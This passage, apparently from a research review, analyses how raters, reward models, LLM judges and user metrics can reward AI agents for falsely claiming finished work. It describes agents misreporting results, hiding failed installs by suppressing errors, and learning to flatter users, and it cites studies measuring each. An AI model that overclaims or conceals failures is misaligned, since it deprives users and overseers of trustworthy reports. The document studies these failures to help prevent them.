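In the calculations above, the rater treats a suspected overclaim as partial work worth 6 and punishes it only once it is detected. A harsher rater might hold the suspicion itself against the report and count a false "done" as 2 from the start. Under each approach, a claim of completion that nobody has checked would score:

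| Chance the rater gives that "done" is true | Score if a false claim counts as 6 | Score if a false claim counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 0% | 6 | 2 |

With the first approach, distrust shrinks the reward for overclaiming but never eliminates it. Even a rater who has stopped believing most claims of finished work scores them above the 6 given for an admission, since some could be true. Distrust also lowers the score of an agent that did all the work by as much as it lowers the score of one that lied. At 40% trust, an agent that reads the last 16 files and truthfully says so scores 1.6 points higher than if it had stopped and admitted it. With a fully informed rater, the difference would be 4 points.

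Under the second approach, once trust falls below 50%, an agent scores higher by stopping early and admitting it than by overclaiming or finishing the job. At 40% trust, an agent that reads all 40 files and accurately reports doing so scores 5.2, while one that stops after 24 and admits it scores 6. Training on these scores would produce candid agents that leave work undone.

A similar case arises in the CUDA example if the installation works only one time in ten. The agent should then install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, because attempting CUDA is worth -2.5 on average. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure scores this correct decision at -4.4 (with r = 1). RLHF therefore selects the agent that attempts the installation with full logging. That agent usually fails, and it wastes the effort to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues prove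 that when the installation succeeds sometimes, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right decision. Attempting the installation and hiding any failure always scores above stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same blank log as stopping does, and the attempt sometimes succeeds.

Distrust corrects the incentive when it is based on the individual agent's record. Suppose an agent finishes 40% of its reviews and always says "done". A rater who knows this record and counts false claims as partial work gives each report 7.6. If the agent starts admitting its gaps and the rater knows that too, its claims of completion score 10 and its admissions 6, which still averages 7.6, so overclaiming gains nothing. If false claims count as 2, always saying "done" averages 5.2, while admitting gaps still averages 7.6. The paper proves more generally that apparent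 and true performance are equal if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and how its environment works, and reasons perfectly from both. The researchers describe these conditions as unrealistic.

Ordinary rating is far from meeting these conditions. If raters judge unlabelled outputs from many versions of an agent, they can only form a general impression of how far to trust "done", and one agent becoming more honest barely changes that impression. At 40% trust, a newly candid agent would still get 7.6 for the reviews it finishes but only 6 for the rest, averaging 6.64, while continuing to overclaim would have earned it an average of 7.6. A reward model trained on past judgments has the same problem, because its scores still reflect how much raters trusted "done" when they made those judgments.

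Lang and colleagues give a small example in which RLHF never selects the best action, however raters choose between the observations they see, even if they stop using expected values. An agent has three possible actions. The best one usually produces the same observation as a mediocre one, but occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome, which the third action always produces. If raters prefer the shared observation, RLHF selects the mediocre action, because it produces that observation every time. If they prefer the other outcome, RLHF selects the third action.

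### Correcting for what the rater believed

Lang and colleagues explore a remedy that changes how the developer interprets the score, without changing what the rater sees. The developer treats a high score for a false "done" as evidence about the value of finished work, because the rater thought the work was probably finished. In the running example, suppose the developer knows that the rater believed the claim with 70% probability. The admission's score shows that partial work is worth 6. If x is the value of full work, then 0.7x + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so x = 10. The developer can now give the overclaiming agent 6 and the agent that read everything 10. This requires a reward model that has access to the trajectory, even though the rater did not.

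The correction can fail even when the developer knows the rater's belief exactly. If the data contained no admissions, the developer would have only the equation 0.7x + 0.3y = 8.8, where y is the value of partial work. Full work at 10 and partial work at 6 fit this equation, but so do full work at 4 and partial work at 20. An agent trained on the second pair would learn to stop early. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes to the true values that leave every expected value under the rater's belief the same and that some set of rewards for individual states could produce. They prove that unlimited comparisons determine the true values up to this ambiguity and an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

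Unlike the NumPy example, the CUDA example leaves the rater's values ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only a weighted average of the values of success with and without suppression. The developer could infer an enormous value for success with suppression and still match every choice the rater made, and an agent trained on that value would hide its errors.

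The researchers compared standard RLHF with the corrected version in four simulated settings, two for the NumPy example and two for the CUDA example. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in both NumPy settings and one CUDA setting, but in the other CUDA setting it still learned to suppress error messages. The theory predicts an ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and the researchers attribute the one success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which standard RLHF would choose correctly but the correction can make the agent worse, because the developer may pick the wrong values from among those that fit.

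Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's belief causes only a small error in the inferred values. In the running example, a developer who assumed 75% trust instead of 70% would infer a value of about 9.7 for full work, rather than 10.

Knowing what a rater believes about a long trajectory is much harder, and beliefs differ among raters. The paper's method requires a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider this unrealistic and suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. For a work report, the features might be whether the agent opened every file and whether the defects are real. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to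 separate the features' effects on the score. The developer's model need not match the rater's beliefs exactly, as long as it is flexible enough to represent any values and feedback consistent with them. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to do this but have not tested it.

Li and colleagues object that belief models require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't extend to the open-ended tasks agents perform. This objection applies most strongly to the original method. The proposal to use pretrained models is partly an attempt to avoid it, but a developer would still need a way to check whether the model had captured what raters thought. Lang and colleagues also mention a less ambitious alternative, combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with some expensive ones from raters who saw everything.

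## How reward models and automated judges pass the preference on

People can't rate every output an agent produces in training, so reward models and LLM judges supply most of the scores. Training on those scores can amplify a slight preference among raters, and a reward model can penalize admissions of unfinished work even if no rater disliked them. Researchers have tested reward models mainly on question answering, but they have also tested LLM judges on complete agent runs.

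### From 60 votes in 100 to 94 reports in 100

If raters choose the overclaim over the admission in 60% of matched pairs, its lead Δ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, as in the earlier example. A reward model learns this lead because the usual training method, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, also describe, minimizes

-0.6 ln σ(Δ) - 0.4 ln σ(-Δ)

Here σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the overclaim, and the expression is lowest where that probability is 0.6.

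The penalty in RLHF for drifting from the starting model is usually β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. With this penalty, the best policy gives each report y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward model's score and π₀(y) is the report's probability under the starting model. This is why training multiplies the odds of overclaim against admission by exp(Δ/β), which with β = 0.1 is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that overclaimed 20% of the time and otherwise admitted the gap had odds of 1 to 4. After training, the odds are about 14.4 to 1, so it overclaims about 94% of the time.

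The penalty is too weak to prevent this. Going from 20% to 94% raises the average score by 0.30 and costs only 0.13 in penalty. A larger β restrains the change much more, as these results for the same starting model show:

| Raters choosing the overclaim | Overclaims after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
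| 70% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |

The amplification works in both directions. If 60% of raters chose the admission instead, the same training would almost eliminate overclaims.

These idealized figures assume that the reward model copies the raters' lead exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the lead is the same for every task. The value of β means little on its own, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. The 94% applies to a model that always writes one of these two reports. A real agent can also leave the unfinished work out of its report or do more of the work, and if the reward model scores finished work highly enough, the agent may learn to read the remaining files.

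### How admissions can lose without a biased rater

Suppose the raters don't dislike admissions. They see all of the work and always choose the report on the better work, but the reward model receives only the closing messages. Developers usually build preference data from separate runs, so the two reports in a pair describe different work. Suppose also that when one report admits a gap and the other claims completion, the one that admits the gap describes the worse work in 70% of pairs.

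If nothing else in the messages indicates which work was better, the reward model's best prediction is that the admission will lose 70% of the time. It therefore learns to score the claim of completion higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is twice the lead that the biased raters produced. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of claiming completion by nearly 4,800.

Statisticians call this confounding. The reward model scores the admission lower because admissions tend to accompany poor work. Its prediction is accurate, and no rater has made a mistake, but a problem arises when the developer trains the agent to raise the predicted score. An agent that has read 24 of 40 files can replace its admission with a claim of completion and raise its predicted score by 0.85 without opening another file.

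The assumption that admissions accompany worse work is plausible, because the runs that ended in an admission missed the most defects in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews. If more careful agents were the ones that admitted gaps, the correlation could be reversed, and the reward model would learn to favour admissions.

The size of the effect also depends on what other evidence of quality the reward model can use. A list of defects gives some indication of how good a review is. Suppose that among reports with equally impressive lists, the one that admits unfinished work accompanies the worse work in only 55% of pairs. The lead would then shrink to ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. It would vanish if the reward model received the trajectory and could judge the work from it as well as the raters did. A developer who shows the trajectory to raters but not to the reward model therefore leaves this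 problem in place. These raters did not dislike admissions, so changing their attitude would not help either. Matched pairs would break the link between the wording and the quality of the work.

### Reward models favour confident wording

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour stated confidence even when the answer stays the same. They used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better. They told the reward models what the confidence scale meant and attached a random rating to each response, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. When two copies of a response differed only in their rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the researchers gave the worse response a high rating and the better one a low rating, the reward models chose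 the worse response much more often than before.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets seldom include prompts asking models to state their confidence. Raters had therefore probably never judged confidence ratings like these. The reward models seem to have learned the tendency from other features of the data and applied it to new wording. They could similarly penalize admissions of unfinished work even if few appeared in their training data.

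Leng and colleagues also found signs of this bias in the trained models. On a set of commonsense questions, preference-trained models mostly stated high confidence, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range of ratings. The researchers then trained new models using the same prompts but different reward models. Those trained with a corrected reward model stated their confidence more accurately than those trained with an ordinary one, which is good evidence that the reward model contributed to the overconfidence.

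To correct the reward model, they gave it further training on four versions of each pair, so that it would score high confidence above low confidence on better responses and below it on worse ones. In one test on school mathematics problems, this reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

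adjusted score = r + 2(r - a)(s - 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence rating, a is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response one point above average gains 0.8 by stating 90% confidence. A response one point below average loses 0.8 at the same confidence but gains 0.6 if it states 20%, so stating doubt can raise the score of a poor answer. Both methods must distinguish good answers from poor ones, and a reward model that receives only the message "I read all 40 files" cannot detect that the agent skipped 16.

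Newer reward models still penalize answers that express doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models, including the leader of a public ranking. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer reduced how often the models scored it above a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The oldest model had the smallest penalty, at 9.4 points, but it was also poor at recognizing correct answers. The other four had penalties between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

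Reward models usually gave a wrong answer a lower score when it expressed doubt, though the doubt should have raised the score. On mathematics questions, the top-ranked model scored the doubtful version of a wrong answer above the plain version less than 1% of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set came on questions with especially plausible wrong answers, where one model scored the doubtful version higher 63% of the time.

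Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and computes the score from it. The researchers fed it pairs of texts that gave the same answer with and without the doubtful phrase, and subtracted the average activation for the plain texts from the average for the doubtful ones. The result is a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents the phrase. From the activation h of any new text, they then removed the part that lies along this direction:

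h_new = h - (p·h)p

The average penalty for doubtful correct answers fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also distinguished to some extent between warranted and unwarranted doubt. On one set of general knowledge questions, the top-ranked model had almost always scored the plain wording of a correct answer above the doubtful wording. After the correction, it scored the plain wording higher 65% of the time when it could already identify the correct answer, but only 34% of the time when it couldn't.

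Fein and colleagues did not test admissions of unfinished work, which may be harder to correct for. "I'm not entirely sure" is weak evidence of an answer's quality, but "I did not open 16 files" reports a real shortcoming. If the reward model has only the closing message, making it ignore admissions could also remove its best evidence that the work is incomplete. Similarly, the researchers could not reduce reward models' preference for agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing it for correct ones or causing other harm.

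### LLM judges and the closing message

LLM judges don't need preference data of their own, but many of them also penalize doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o marked 92.7% of correct, plainly worded responses as correct, but only 73.7% when the same responses contained an expression of doubt. The smallest judge, Llama 3 8B, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo instead marked slightly more responses as correct when they expressed doubt.

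Nine human judges did a smaller version of the same task and were accurate on 87.3% of plain responses and 87.0% of responses that expressed doubt. With a reference answer to check against, people could ignore the wording. A developer who replaced them with GPT-4o would therefore have added a penalty for doubt that the human ratings did not contain. All five LLM judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current judges may do better on this task.

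In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined simulated customer-service runs in which an agent had to complete tasks such as issuing a refund. A program checked the database afterwards, so the true outcome was known. Advani separated failed runs in which the agent claimed to have completed an action, which he called false successes, from those in which it acknowledged that it couldn't or handed the customer to a human. Five LLM judges then estimated whether the agent had completed the task.

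The judges could barely tell false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best combination of judge and instructions rated the false success as more likely to have failed 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of runs with known outcomes scored about 83%, so the text contained clues that the judges missed or misread.

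When both runs had failed, the judges did worse than chance, rating the run with the acknowledged failure as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and the instructions. Advani attributes this to confident closing language, but the wording of the report can't be the whole explanation, because the result held when he removed the closing message and even when he left only the customer's messages and the tool records. Runs that end in an acknowledged failure probably contain other signs of trouble, such as an error or an action the agent never attempted. The same kind of confounding can mislead a reward model.

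A smaller test changed only the agent's closing message. Advani took runs that ended in an acknowledged failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the message as a confident claim of success, leaving the tool records unchanged. "I'm unable to process this refund", for instance, became a statement that the refund had gone through. The rewrites changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 11 of 45 runs each (24%), although both judges had the tool records that contradicted the new message. This is close to a matched-pair test of admissions against overclaims, with LLM judges in place of human raters. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 39%.

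### Judges that accept unfinished computer tasks

The largest of these tests of judges concerns agents that operate computers and phones by clicking, typing and running commands. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 runs and had three people label each one as a success or a failure, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. They then asked 27 models that can read both text and images to judge the runs. Each judge received the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, along with the last five screenshots. The researchers also assembled a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. Some of the results were:

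| Judge | Failed runs accepted, all runs | Failed runs accepted, hard set | Successful runs rejected, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13% | 38% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 99% | 0.2% |

Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for two-thirds of errors across all judges. A few judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, were stricter, but they rejected more successful runs.

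Sun and colleagues suggest that judges believe an agent's false claims of completion because they rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Their main evidence comes from varying what the judges received. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges received altered accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same judge was run twice with some randomness.

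This shows that the text matters, but not that claims of completion mislead judges. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped on balance. Most of the loss came from removing the actions, since removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The screenshot tests changed which images were included but never removed them all. The researchers also did not test the closing claim separately. Advani's rewriting test did, and its results support their explanation, though it used a different kind of task and far fewer runs.

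A majority vote of three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, and training can require millions of judgments, so developers have a reason to use cheaper judges, many of which accept more failed runs. Sun and colleagues instead trained two open reward models on about 100,000 judgments, including training to catch false claims of success. They kept only runs on which several strong judges agreed, though this filter cannot remove errors that all the judges share. The larger model accepted 14% of failed runs, close to the rate of the best judges, at a small fraction of the cost.

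Better instructions might also make a judge pass fewer failures. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues had a program repeatedly revise a judge's written criteria, keeping the revisions that best matched the known outcomes of a small set of runs. On new customer-service runs, the judge passed a failure in 17.3% of cases with generic criteria and 11.5% with the revised ones. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and the whole difference comes from three runs. The improvement in overall agreement comes from the same three runs and, as they acknowledge, is not statistically significant (p = 0.248), so the drop in false passes could also easily be chance.

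Even a much better judge would leave an incentive to overclaim if it gave only a verdict of success or failure. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an agent gets 0 both for admitting it didn't finish and for an overclaim the judge catches. Overclaiming therefore has a higher expected score than admitting failure unless the judge is certain to catch it. If Claude Opus 4.8 accepted overclaims at the same 11% rate as failed runs in general, and never passed an admission, an overclaim would score 0.11 more on average. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum would triple the odds of overclaiming. At the 30% rate from the hard set, it would multiply them by about 20.

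## How users respond, and what product metrics record

Users depend on an agent's work, so they have more reason than paid raters or LLM judges to punish overclaims, but they can't do so until they discover them. Developers can record a user's initial reaction to a report much more easily than the reaction to a later discovery.

### Satisfaction when the report arrives

The closest test of how users react to agents' work reports used a language model in place of human users. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the model played 44 invented people, including domain experts, older adults and people working to a deadline. Each persona asked a web-browsing agent, in its own words, either to find information or to do something on a replica of a real site, such as order food or send an email. When the agent finished, the persona rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and judged whether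 the task was done. For tasks that required an action on a site, the researchers then showed the persona what had changed there and asked again.

Li and colleagues examined failed actions that the same agent had completed when it received the original instruction instead of the persona's version. In 205 of these runs, the agent had not simply stopped where the user asked it to. The ratings differed according to whether its closing message matched the outcome:

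| Closing message | Runs | Satisfaction at delivery | Judged done at delivery | Satisfaction after seeing the site | Judged done after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported the outcome | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Reported it accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

At delivery, the personas were 0.34 points more satisfied with the misreported failures. After they saw the site, both groups of ratings fell by about 0.8 points, and the difference was still 0.32. The false claims of success therefore probably don't explain the higher ratings. If they did, exposing them should have removed most of the difference, and annoyance at the deception could have reversed it.

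The agents that misreported may have got further with the task, which would explain part of their higher rating. Or the personas may have gone on believing the message, since a third of them still judged the task done after seeing the site. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two kinds of message described different runs. The sample is also small. Even if all 205 runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between 55% and 41% would arise by chance about one time in 20, and many of the runs involved the same tasks.

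The simulated users are a further weakness. Two people rated the agents' work on 22 of the 74 tasks. Their scores at delivery matched the persona's exactly only 37% of the time, although nearly four in five were within one point. Of the scores given after seeing the site, fewer than two-thirds were within one point. A language model playing a customer may accept claims more readily than a real customer would, or lower its score less when a claim proves false. Li and colleagues caution that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real users.

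The same experiment suggests that users don't always mind hearing that work is unfinished. In another 138 runs, the agent stopped before the last step because the persona had asked for a draft or a chance to review. The agent said that it had sent nothing, and satisfaction averaged 3.69, higher than for either group in the table. When an agent skips 16 files without warning, the user's disappointment could come from the unexpected gap rather than from being told about it.

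Ratings of the requested stops then fell to 1.86 when the personas saw that nothing had changed on the site. This is probably an artefact of the test. The language model playing each persona still had the original instruction to finish the action, and seems to have judged the outcome against that instruction instead of its own request to stop.

### Wrong answers please people more than refusals

Research with human participants comes from question answering. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, with answers that appeared to come from an AI system in real time. About half of the answers were correct. The researchers had made the others wrong by altering important facts. For one group the system always answered, while for the other four it refused two or four of the questions, either with or without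 a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The averages for the groups that saw refusals were:

| Refusals among 18 responses | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

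Participants in every group gave wrong answers higher satisfaction ratings than refusals, by between 1.1 and 1.8 points. They rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points lower than correct ones for accuracy on a five-point scale, so they had not mistaken one for the other. Their suspicion lowered their satisfaction with wrong answers, but not nearly enough to make them prefer a refusal. A system trained on these satisfaction ratings would therefore score better by guessing than by refusing, even when its guess was certain to be wrong.

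An admission of unfinished work should fare better than these refusals, because the user still gets the part the agent did. The participants also had no use for the answers and lost nothing when one was wrong, so in this respect they resembled paid raters more than users. One false answer said that American lawyers may bend the truth to protect their clients, which would matter a great deal to someone relying on it.

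Giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused two questions, but the smaller rise with four refusals was not statistically significant. The reasons said only that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. An agent that names the files it skipped might gain more, but it might lose that advantage if it reported a gap at the end of every long task.

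Participants judged the system as a whole less harshly than its individual refusals. After the last question, they rated it on 13 items covering qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the five groups did not differ significantly. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. A developer would therefore see a large penalty for refusing in ratings of individual responses, but hardly any in a survey of the same people at the end.

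Participants also did not rate answers from the systems that refused some questions as more accurate or more confident than those from the system that always answered. This matters for work reports because admitting gaps can lower a candid agent's scores. If those admissions made users more inclined to believe the agent when it said "done", its reports on finished work would score higher, which could offset the loss. Nahar and colleagues found no sign of such a benefit within 18 questions, but their participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not tell whether the caution was justified.

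### After the user finds the gap

Real users' reactions to false work reports appear in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to have them logged. Yang and colleagues looked for cases in which a developer challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They traced what happened next in 286 of them:

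| Follow-up after the false report | Average | Median | Highest tenth of cases start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further messages from the user | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded minutes of agent activity | 12.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |

The minutes exclude the gaps between the agent's output and the developer's next message, including any time the developer spent reading and checking. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The developer noticed that the pull request, the page for reviewing the changes, still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to the wrong repository and had to find the right one and push again.

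Users also expressed more dissatisfaction in the challenged cases than in other sessions. Yang and colleagues had a language model label the emotion in 849 messages from the challenged cases and 849 from other sessions, then reviewed the labels. The model marked 40.28% of the messages from challenged cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of the others. Part of the difference arises because the researchers selected only cases that include an objection. When the first challenge in each case was excluded, 30.71% of the remaining messages were still marked as dissatisfied, so the dissatisfaction continued after the initial complaint.

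These figures don't show how much of the dissatisfaction the false reports caused. Many of the developers were dealing with software that didn't work. One rebuilt the program after the agent reported a fix and found it "broken still", which would have been annoying even if the agent had admitted that the fix might fail. Some of the follow-up was work that someone had to do anyway, such as pushing the changes to the right repository. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that software failures may have contributed. A comparison with sessions in which agents admitted similar failures at once would help separate the effect of the false reports from that of the failures, but the study has no such group.

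Selection also affects the comparison, because the 286 cases include only developers who found the problem and cared enough to object. Those who found it and fixed it themselves would be missing, and they may have been less annoyed or may have given up on the agent.

The question-answering game described earlier provides better evidence that discovering errors damages trust. Zhou and colleagues' participants still made worse decisions after a run of confident errors had ended. But they saw the correct answer after every round, while users of an agent rarely get such prompt and regular feedback and never discover some false reports.

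### Which false reports users notice

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which an agent departed from what a developer had asked for or wanted, and counted only those in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. This gave 16,118 episodes. In 22.58% of them, or about 3,600, the agent misreported the state of its own work, for instance by saying that a test or deployment had succeeded when the next message showed that it hadn't.

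Developers who fix the code without complaining, or who never notice the problem, leave no objection to count, and Tang and colleagues say their study does not cover these cases. The researchers expect the undercount to vary by type of failure, because developers are more likely to complain about a violated instruction than about a small coding error they can fix in seconds. An overclaim about a file review seems especially easy to miss, because the developer gets no warning like the conflicts in the pull-request case.

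Data from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many false reports go unchallenged. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and examined one work report from each where possible. In 162 sessions, the report contained at least one false or unsupported claim. At that rate, the 5,785 sessions would contain about 1,900 such reports, counting only one per session. To find challenged claims, the researchers had started from 1,221 episodes of misreporting that Tang and colleagues identified through developers' objections. If each episode came from a different session and concerned a different report, about a third of the false reports would still have drawn no objection.

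The true share could be very different. Some of the false claims were minor, such as a wrong count, and a developer might have noticed them and not cared. The random sample also left out sessions the researchers had already used. On the other hand, many sessions contain several reports, and some of the 1,221 episodes probably came from the same session, so the number that drew no objection could be much higher than this estimate.

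Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used samples of them to draw up 23 categories of failure, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't want, for instance by falsely claiming to have done something. A language model then applied the categories to the whole collection and found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure. The researchers also presented scenarios to 73 experienced users of AI agents and asked which failures they would notice. Participants thought the failures they rated most severe would be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will tend to underrepresent the failures that matter most to users.

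People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't. They may have learned what to look for. But people who had met the failure without noticing it would have said they had never experienced it. The researchers also found that users' unprompted memories were a poor guide to how common failures were, because people often failed to recall many of the kinds they had met. A developer who asks users what went wrong last month will probably miss some overclaims that users did discover.

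Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found fewer episodes per user message over the 15 months to April 2026, while misreporting grew as a share of episodes. Agents may have improved, or developers may have checked reports less closely as they handed over longer jobs, and so objected less often. The growth in misreporting was not statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions when the researchers analysed them separately. Part of it may therefore reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting made up a larger share of episodes.

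### An early cost and a late one

An agent that admits its work is unfinished disappoints the user immediately. If it overclaims instead, the user's opinion of it doesn't suffer until they discover the problem, but then probably suffers more. This delay can make overclaiming look better to a developer even if it leaves users worse off.

Suppose an agent loses one unit of a user's goodwill when it admits that work is unfinished, and ten units when the user discovers an overclaim. If users eventually discover 30% of overclaims, the average loss per overclaim is three units, so an agent that wanted to keep its users' goodwill should admit its gaps. But if the developer records reactions only during the first week, when a fifth of those discoveries happen, it sees users discover only 6% of overclaims. The average recorded loss is then 0.6 units, which makes overclaiming look better than admitting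 a gap.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general condition. If an admission lowers the score by a and a discovered overclaim lowers it by D, the overclaim looks better whenever users discover less than a/D of overclaims (10% here) while the developer is still measuring. The earlier break-even calculation used the rate at which whoever assigns the score catches false reports. Users may well catch a false report, but only after the developer has recorded the score.

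A user who discovers a defect late may also not connect it to the agent's false report of what it had read. If a refund fails two months after the review because of a defect in the notification folder, the user can make that connection only by remembering that the agent claimed to have read the folder. They may instead blame the programmer who wrote the code, or assume that the agent read the file and overlooked the mistake.

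Measuring over a longer period would help, but it makes training slower. It also makes it harder to tell which version of an agent caused a user to lose goodwill towards the product, because the user might work with many versions over several months.

### What the metrics count as success

Developers rarely have a direct measure of goodwill. They have product signals, and each of these treats admissions and overclaims differently:

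| Product signal | After an admission | After an overclaim nobody discovers | After an overclaim the user discovers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at delivery | Reflects any disappointment | Reflects work that seems finished | Same as if nobody had discovered it |
| No objection in the conversation | Depends on how the developer classifies a request to finish | Counts as success | Counts as success if the conversation is over |
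| Number of messages | Rises if the user asks for the rest | Stays low | Rises if the user returns to complain |
| Agent's code kept in the project | Depends on the code | Includes undiscovered defects | Falls if the user removes the code |

The ratings users give when an agent delivers its work are a weak measure of whether it did what they asked. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users rated a successful action higher than a failed one only 62% of the time (counting ties as half; chance would give 50%). That rose to 76% for the same work after they saw what had changed on the site, so a large part of the problem was how little they knew when they first rated it.

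A user's silence is also ambiguous. One measure used with SWE-chat counts an answer as accepted if the user doesn't push back, so an undetected overclaim scores as a success. Admitting unfinished work could count against the agent if the user replies "Then read the other 16 files" and the developer's software classes this as a correction. In 90.67% of their episodes, Tang and colleagues could not tell from the conversation whether anyone had resolved the problem. They note that people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, another reason not to treat silence as approval.

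False reports can increase engagement. Those that Yang and colleagues traced led to an average of four more user messages and dozens of extra agent actions. A developer who counted messages or time spent with the agent would record this repair work as heavier use of the product. Return visits are unreliable for the same reason. Tang and colleagues found that when one session in a project contained an episode that drew an objection, the next session did too 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had no such episode. Some of these users may have come back because the first session had left something broken.

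Whether code stays in the project is a better test, since users have had time to find problems. SWE-chat found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final version developers saved, according to Tang and colleagues. But developers also discard working code when they change their minds and keep faulty code they haven't examined. The measure can't be used for a file review, which produces no code.

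### Training on product signals

Several developers have described training models on users' reactions. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

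This is good evidence that approval at the time can mislead a developer about a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about the thumbs-up itself, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also concerns flattery in conversation, where the user can read everything the model has produced. Users of an agent that skipped 16 files don't know that it skipped them, and might have rated its report differently if they had.

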